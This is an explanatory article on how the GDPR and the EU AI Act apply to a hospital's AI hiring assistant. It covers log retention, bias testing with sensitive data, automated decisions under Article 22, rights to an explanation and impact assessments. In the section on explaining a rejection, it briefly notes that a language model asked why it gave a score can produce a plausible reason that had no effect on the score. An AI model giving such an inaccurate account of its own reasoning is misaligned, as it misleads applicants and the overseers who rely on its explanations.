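The GDPR applies to the hospital's hiring assistant from the first application it reads, because a CV, a score and a place in a ranking are personal data. The hospital decides why and how to use this data, so it is the controller. The software firm is the processor as long as it handles applications only on the hospital's behalf. The AI Act leaves the GDPR in force, as the European Union confirmed in the AI Omnibus, so the hospital must follow the GDPR even when it keeps a log that the Act requires.

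The GDPR and the AI Act often support each other. Both require the hospital to know how the assistant affects applicants and to step in when it goes wrong. They conflict mainly over how much data the hospital should keep and whether it should collect sensitive data to check for discrimination.

### How long to keep the logs

The AI Act requires the firm and the hospital to each keep the logs they control for a period that suits the assistant's purpose, and for at least six months, unless other EU or national law provides otherwise. The GDPR sets no number of months, but the hospital may keep only the data it needs, and only for as long as it needs it.

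The AI Act and the GDPR conflict little during the first six months, because the AI Act obliges the hospital to keep the logs and a legal obligation is one of the GDPR's six legal bases for processing personal data. The harder questions are what goes into the logs and what the hospital may keep afterwards. An engineer looking for a fault would want to keep every CV, prompt and answer indefinitely, but most of that material concerns people the hospital never hired.

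The hospital could use this scheme:

| Record | Contents | When the hospital deletes it |
|---|---|---|
| Decision log | Applicant's code, vacancy, score, shortlist result, any override and who made it, model version | Six months after filling the vacancy |
| Application and summary | The text the assistant read and wrote | With the decision log, unless the applicant is hired or asks to stay on file |
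| Key | The name behind each code, held by a separate team | With the decision log |
| Monthly totals | How many women and men applied and reached the shortlist, by model version | Two years after it stops using the assistant |
| Disputed cases | All records of the decisions concerned | When the dispute or investigation ends |

The scheme meets the AI Act's six-month minimum because the assistant creates every log entry before the hospital fills the post, so each entry is more than six months old when the hospital deletes it. The scheme would also have worked for the May 2028 model update, after which the share of women reaching the shortlist fell from 30% to 22%. When the hospital noticed the drop on 1 June, it still had the March and May applications, which the firm needed to compare the old model with the new one.

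A slower decline would be harder to investigate. If the women's rate fell by one percentage point a month, the hospital might not notice until the winter, after it had deleted the spring's applications. The totals would show when the decline began and under which model version, but the firm could no longer rerun the original applications and would have to use its own fixed set of test applications.

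Under the GDPR, the scheme's main strength is that it separates the log from the CVs and names, so a technician can check the scores without learning who applied. If a rejected applicant asks for erasure after two months, the hospital can refuse to erase the log entry, because Article 17 exempts data that the law requires a controller to keep. The log also contains data about the recruiters. The hospital may use this data to check whether they oversee the assistant properly, but ranking them by speed would be a new purpose that needs its own justification.

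Six months may be too short to cover legal claims in some countries. In Germany, a rejected applicant normally has two months to claim compensation for discrimination, so the hospital would learn of the claim before it deleted anything. French law allows five years from the discovery of the discrimination. A French hospital could justify keeping a small, locked record of each decision for longer than six months, but keeping the full text of every application would be hard to justify.

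The hospital can keep the monthly totals for years because they are usually anonymous. They are not anonymous when the groups are too small. For example, if only one woman applied to be a surgeon, a total of "one woman, none shortlisted" describes her.

### Testing for bias with sensitive data

Under the GDPR's ordinary rules, the hospital can compare the assistant's results for women and men, because sex is not special category data. The GDPR bans the processing of data on ethnic origin, religion and health unless an exception applies, so the hospital needs an exception before it can check whether the assistant disadvantages applicants with a disability or from an ethnic minority. It could ask applicants for explicit consent, but consent must be freely given, and someone who wants a job may feel unable to refuse.

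The AI Act also allows special category data to be used to detect and correct bias. Article 10(5) of the original Act allowed this only for providers of high-risk systems. Article 4a extends it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and models. The firm could therefore have run such a test under Article 10(5), but the hospital can rely on the Act only under Article 4a.

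These tests are part of the firm's duty to examine its data for bias. The hospital can choose whether to run them, because Article 4a expressly creates no obligation for deployers. The bias it looks for must be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and discrimination in hiring clearly qualifies.

The processing must be strictly necessary, and both the firm and the hospital must meet six conditions:

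- Other data, including artificial or anonymised data, would not be effective.
- Technical limits prevent reuse of the data, and state-of-the-art measures protect them, including replacing names with codes.
- Only authorised people bound by confidentiality have access, under strict and documented controls.
- No other party receives the data or gains access to them.
- The company deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
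- Its GDPR records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

Because of the first condition, the firm should begin with artificial applications and swap the names, as it could when testing for a preference for men. Swapping names would miss a penalty for foreign nursing diplomas, which affects some ethnic groups more than others. If the firm can show that artificial data do not reveal this kind of bias, it has a good argument for using real data.

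The ban on sharing causes difficulty when two organisations each hold part of the evidence. The hospital might know applicants' ethnic origin from a voluntary survey, and the firm knows how the model works, but the hospital is not allowed to send the survey answers to the firm. The hospital can do the calculation itself and send only totals. It is less clear whether a cloud company that stores the answers counts as another party. The GDPR does not treat such a processor as a "third party", but Article 4a uses the broader words "other parties", so a cautious hospital would keep the answers on its own computers.

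Small numbers also make a single month's results unreliable. Suppose 50 applicants a month say in the survey that they belong to an ethnic minority and 450 say they do not, and that 22% of the first group and 31% of the second reach the shortlist. If both groups had equal chances, a gap this large would still appear in about one month in five. If the same rates continued for six months, the chance of seeing such a gap would fall to about one in 800. The hospital can calculate each month's totals, delete the individual answers and later add up the totals, so it does not have to keep the answers for six months.

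The condition on records will also apply to a medium-sized firm, despite a reform now close to adoption. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that on 24 November 2026 the European Parliament approved an exemption from the GDPR's record-keeping duty for companies with up to 1,000 employees. The exemption does not cover processing that is likely to put people's rights at high risk, which very probably includes scoring job applicants.

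Data protection authorities supported the extension in principle but objected to the Commission's first draft. In *EDPB-EDPS Joint Opinion 1/2026* (2026), the EDPB and the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who supervises the EU's own institutions, accepted that undetected bias can harm more people than the test itself, and that no list of high-risk systems can include every dangerous one. But the draft had replaced "strictly necessary" with "necessary", and they wanted the stricter standard back. For systems that are not high-risk, they asked legislators to define the permitted cases clearly and limit them to sufficiently serious risks. They also asked for examples, and said the word "may" left it unclear whether the article created a duty or only a permission.

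The final text meets most of these objections. Legislators restored the strict necessity requirement, stated that deployers have no duty to test, and gave the example of tools that score applications for public permits. They relied on the list of harms that the bias must be likely to cause rather than adding a general threshold of serious risk. Some specialists remain dissatisfied. In *A view from Brussels*, Roccia quotes Stephan Geering, a privacy officer at the education software company Blackboard, who thinks "the balance isn't quite right yet".

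The EDPB and EDPS also stressed that data protection authorities are primarily responsible for supervising the use of Article 4a. The hospital could therefore have to explain a single bias test to two authorities. The market surveillance authority would ask whether the test found the discrimination, and the data protection authority would ask whether the hospital needed so much data to find it.

### When a ranking counts as a decision

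Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. The Court of Justice treats this as a ban that applies even if nobody invokes it. The ban does not apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has given explicit consent. If the controller relies on a contract or consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their view and contest the decision.

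The GDPR restricts solely automated decisions that significantly affect people. Rejection for a job is significant enough, and the GDPR's recitals give online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The hospital would argue that its recruiters, rather than the assistant, choose whom to interview.

The Court's judgment in *SCHUFA Holding* (7 December 2023) weakens that defence. A bank had refused someone a loan after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit-rating company. SCHUFA argued that it only calculated the score and that the bank made the decision. The Court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a poor score almost always led to refusal. The Court was also concerned that if only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have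 to explain the score and the bank would be unable to.

In the example, the assistant shortlisted 304 of 1,000 applicants in March. Suppose the recruiters interviewed 100 people, of whom 97 were on the shortlist. The recruiters chose which shortlisted applicants to interview, so a human made a real decision about them. But only three of the 696 applicants below the mark got an interview. For those 696, the score determined the outcome almost as completely as SCHUFA's score did for borrowers, so Article 22 probably applies.

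The test of how strongly a person relies on a score makes just as much sense within one organisation as between two. The hospital therefore gains little by arguing that the ruling closed a gap between two companies, while it controls both the scoring and the interviews. The EDPB's *Guidelines 3/2025 on the interplay between the DSA and the GDPR* (2026) also support a broad reading of "decision" in Article 22, which may include a social network's choice of which posts to show someone, notably if that choice can have serious consequences. A ranking that determines whose application a recruiter reads is at least as serious.

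If Article 22 applies, none of the exceptions fits well. Automated shortlisting is hard to call necessary for an employment contract when recruiters used to read the applications themselves, and an applicant's consent may not be freely given. The Commission's proposed data Omnibus would help the hospital by letting a controller rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision (Pažereckaitė, Geering and Roccia, *AI Act and GDPR Interplay*). Until such a change becomes law, the hospital's safest course is to ensure that recruiters really make the decisions, which also helps meet the AI Act's duty of human oversight.

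Putting a person in charge may not be enough to achieve this. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Wilson, Sim and colleagues at the University of Washington asked 528 people to choose candidates for interview with the help of a simulated AI. The candidates' names and memberships suggested their race. All were equally qualified except one weak candidate, included to disguise the study's purpose. Across 1,526 hiring scenarios, people given no AI advice or unbiased advice chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, participants favoured it too, up to 90% of the time. Some followed biased advice even though they considered it poor or unimportant.

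The participants were not professional recruiters and had no reason to fear a discrimination claim, so the 90% figure may not hold in a hospital. But the experiment shows that people who choose fairly on their own can stop doing so after seeing a biased recommendation. Taking a test of unconscious associations first helped modestly, making participants 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit common stereotypes about race and status.

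A better safeguard is to have recruiters judge a random sample of applications before they see the scores. The same exercise would keep the assistant from learning its own bias. If a recruiter would have invited many people whom the assistant ranked low, the cutoff score is too high or the ranking is faulty. The hospital should also check how often recruiters override the assistant, though a low rate proves little alone, since recruiters may agree with the ranking because it is good or because they have stopped reading the applications.

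### Explaining a rejection

Under Article 15 of the GDPR, a person subject to an Article 22 decision can also ask for "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice interpreted this phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles actually used to turn her data into that result. Telling her how different data would have changed the result might be enough, but giving her a complex formula would not, because she could not understand it.

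A company that claims its method is a trade secret must still give the disputed information to the data protection authority or court, which then decides how much the person may see.

A useful answer for a nurse whose application scored 58 when the mark was 65 might be that the assistant overlooked two years of part-time work and would have given her 67 if it had counted them. The firm should get this answer by rerunning the application with the part-time work stated more clearly. Asking the model why it gave her 58 is not enough, because a language model can produce a plausible reason that had no effect on the score, and the Court requires the principles actually applied. The firm also needs the model version that made the decision, which an update may have replaced.

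Article 86 of the AI Act gives applicants a separate right to an explanation. It matters most when recruiters make real decisions and Article 22 of the GDPR therefore does not apply.

| | GDPR, Articles 15 and 22 | AI Act, Article 86 |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions covered | Solely automated ones, including scores on which others rely strongly | Those based on the output of most high-risk systems in listed uses, even if a human decides |
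| Required effect | Legal or similarly significant | The same, and the person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights |
| Who explains | The controller | The deployer |
| What they explain | How the system used the person's data to reach the result | The system's role in the process and the main elements of the decision |

The hospital is both controller and deployer, so the nurse can contact the same office under either law. The right to an explanation in Article 86 applies only where other EU law does not already provide it, which should prevent two parallel procedures. Under Article 86, a shortlisted applicant whom a recruiter rejected could also learn that the assistant's summary called her a weak communicator and that the recruiter had relied on this. She could then use the GDPR to challenge the summary as inaccurate, whereas Article 86 gives her only the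 explanation.

### The data protection impact assessment

The hospital must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using the assistant. Article 35 of the GDPR expressly requires one when a controller systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. The decisions need not be solely automated, so the hospital needs an assessment even if its recruiters read every application.

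In the assessment, the hospital must describe the processing and its purposes, judge whether the processing is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to applicants, and set out measures to address them. It must also consult its data protection officer and, where appropriate, seek the views of applicants or their representatives. If a high risk would remain despite the measures, the hospital must consult the data protection authority before it starts the processing.

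Article 35(11) requires the controller to review, where necessary, whether its processing still matches the assessment, at least when the risk changes. The risk to women changed on 1 May, when the developer updated the model, but the hospital did not know until 1 June. The GDPR doesn't require the developer to tell the hospital about updates. The hospital should therefore require the firm to pass on advance notice of each new version, and the hospital should do a short review each time. If the firm's tests show no change in results, a dated note may be enough. If they show a gap, the hospital has to reconsider the risks and safeguards before it accepts the update.

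The fundamental rights impact assessment under the AI Act overlaps with much of the data protection impact assessment. Both describe how the hospital uses the assistant, whom it affects, what could go wrong and how staff oversee it. The AI Omnibus allows the hospital to write these parts once and refer to them in the other document. The data protection assessment must also cover the legal basis, retention periods and security, while the fundamental rights assessment must also cover harms that do not depend on personal data and how applicants can complain. The hospital routinely sends only the fundamental rights assessment to an authority.

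Roccia reports that Gintarė Pažereckaitė, a legal officer at the EDPB, expects most organisations that need a fundamental rights assessment to need a data protection assessment too, but not the reverse. The supermarket chain, for example, can use the same assistant without a fundamental rights assessment but still needs a data protection assessment. The GDPR is therefore more important than the AI Act for assessing most private employers' hiring tools.

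### Who is responsible when the tool learns from applicants?

Suppose the firm wants to train the next version of its assistant on the hospital's applications and hiring decisions. If the hospital instructs it to adapt the assistant for the hospital alone, the firm can remain a processor. If the firm uses the data to improve the product it sells to everyone, it becomes a controller, like a model developer that trains on its customers' chats. It then needs its own legal basis, probably legitimate interests.

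The hospital remains responsible for its decision to hand over the data. Applicants sent their CVs to get a job, so the hospital must check whether using them to improve software is compatible with that purpose. A public authority also cannot rely on legitimate interests to process data in performing its public tasks. A clause in the firm's standard contract that allows "service improvement" does not solve these problems, and the hospital would do better to delete it unless it can justify the disclosure.

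If the hospital and the firm plan the training together, they may be joint controllers. For example, the hospital might have its recruiters label old applications so that the firm can build a nursing-jobs module that both will use. They would then have to agree on who informs applicants and answers their requests, and an applicant could exercise her rights against either of them.

The firm's role is less clear when it monitors the assistant to comply with the AI Act. It is meeting its own duty, which suggests that it is a controller, but the hospital supplies the data and has a monitoring duty too. The hospital can avoid most of this question by sending the firm only anonymous totals. When the firm needs individual applications to trace a fault, the contract should state what it may see and for how long, and should prohibit it from training on them.

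### The delayed joint guidelines

The Commission and the EDPB are preparing joint guidelines that should answer some of these questions. The EDPB's *109th Plenary meeting* confirmed in October 2025 that the Board was working on them with the AI Office. In *Joint guidelines on GDPR-AI Act interplay to come soon, EDPS says*, Andrews reported that the European Data Protection Supervisor, Wojciech Wiewiórowski, expected them in November to be ready by early 2026. In January 2026 the EDPB and EDPS promised them for "later this year". In June Roccia wrote that a first draft could come soon and the final version might follow by the end of 2026. No draft appears to have been published by early December.

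The subjects planned for the guidelines closely match the hospital's difficulties. Pažereckaitė and colleagues list transparency, risk assessment, accountability, responsibility along the supply chain, bias detection and decisions made with AI. The guidelines are to include concrete examples and may confirm that one document can serve as both impact assessments.

In March an EU official said the guidelines would not wait for the changes then under negotiation, as Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *EU guidance on AI Act, GDPR interplay won’t wait for amendments*. The AI Omnibus has since become law, so the guidelines can cover Article 4a in its final form. The data Omnibus was still in the legislative process on 3 December, according to Pliauškaitė. If it changes the rules on automated decisions after the guidelines appear, the Commission and the Board will have to revise their guidance to employers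 on Article 22, possibly within months of when the AI Act's duties for hiring tools begin to apply.
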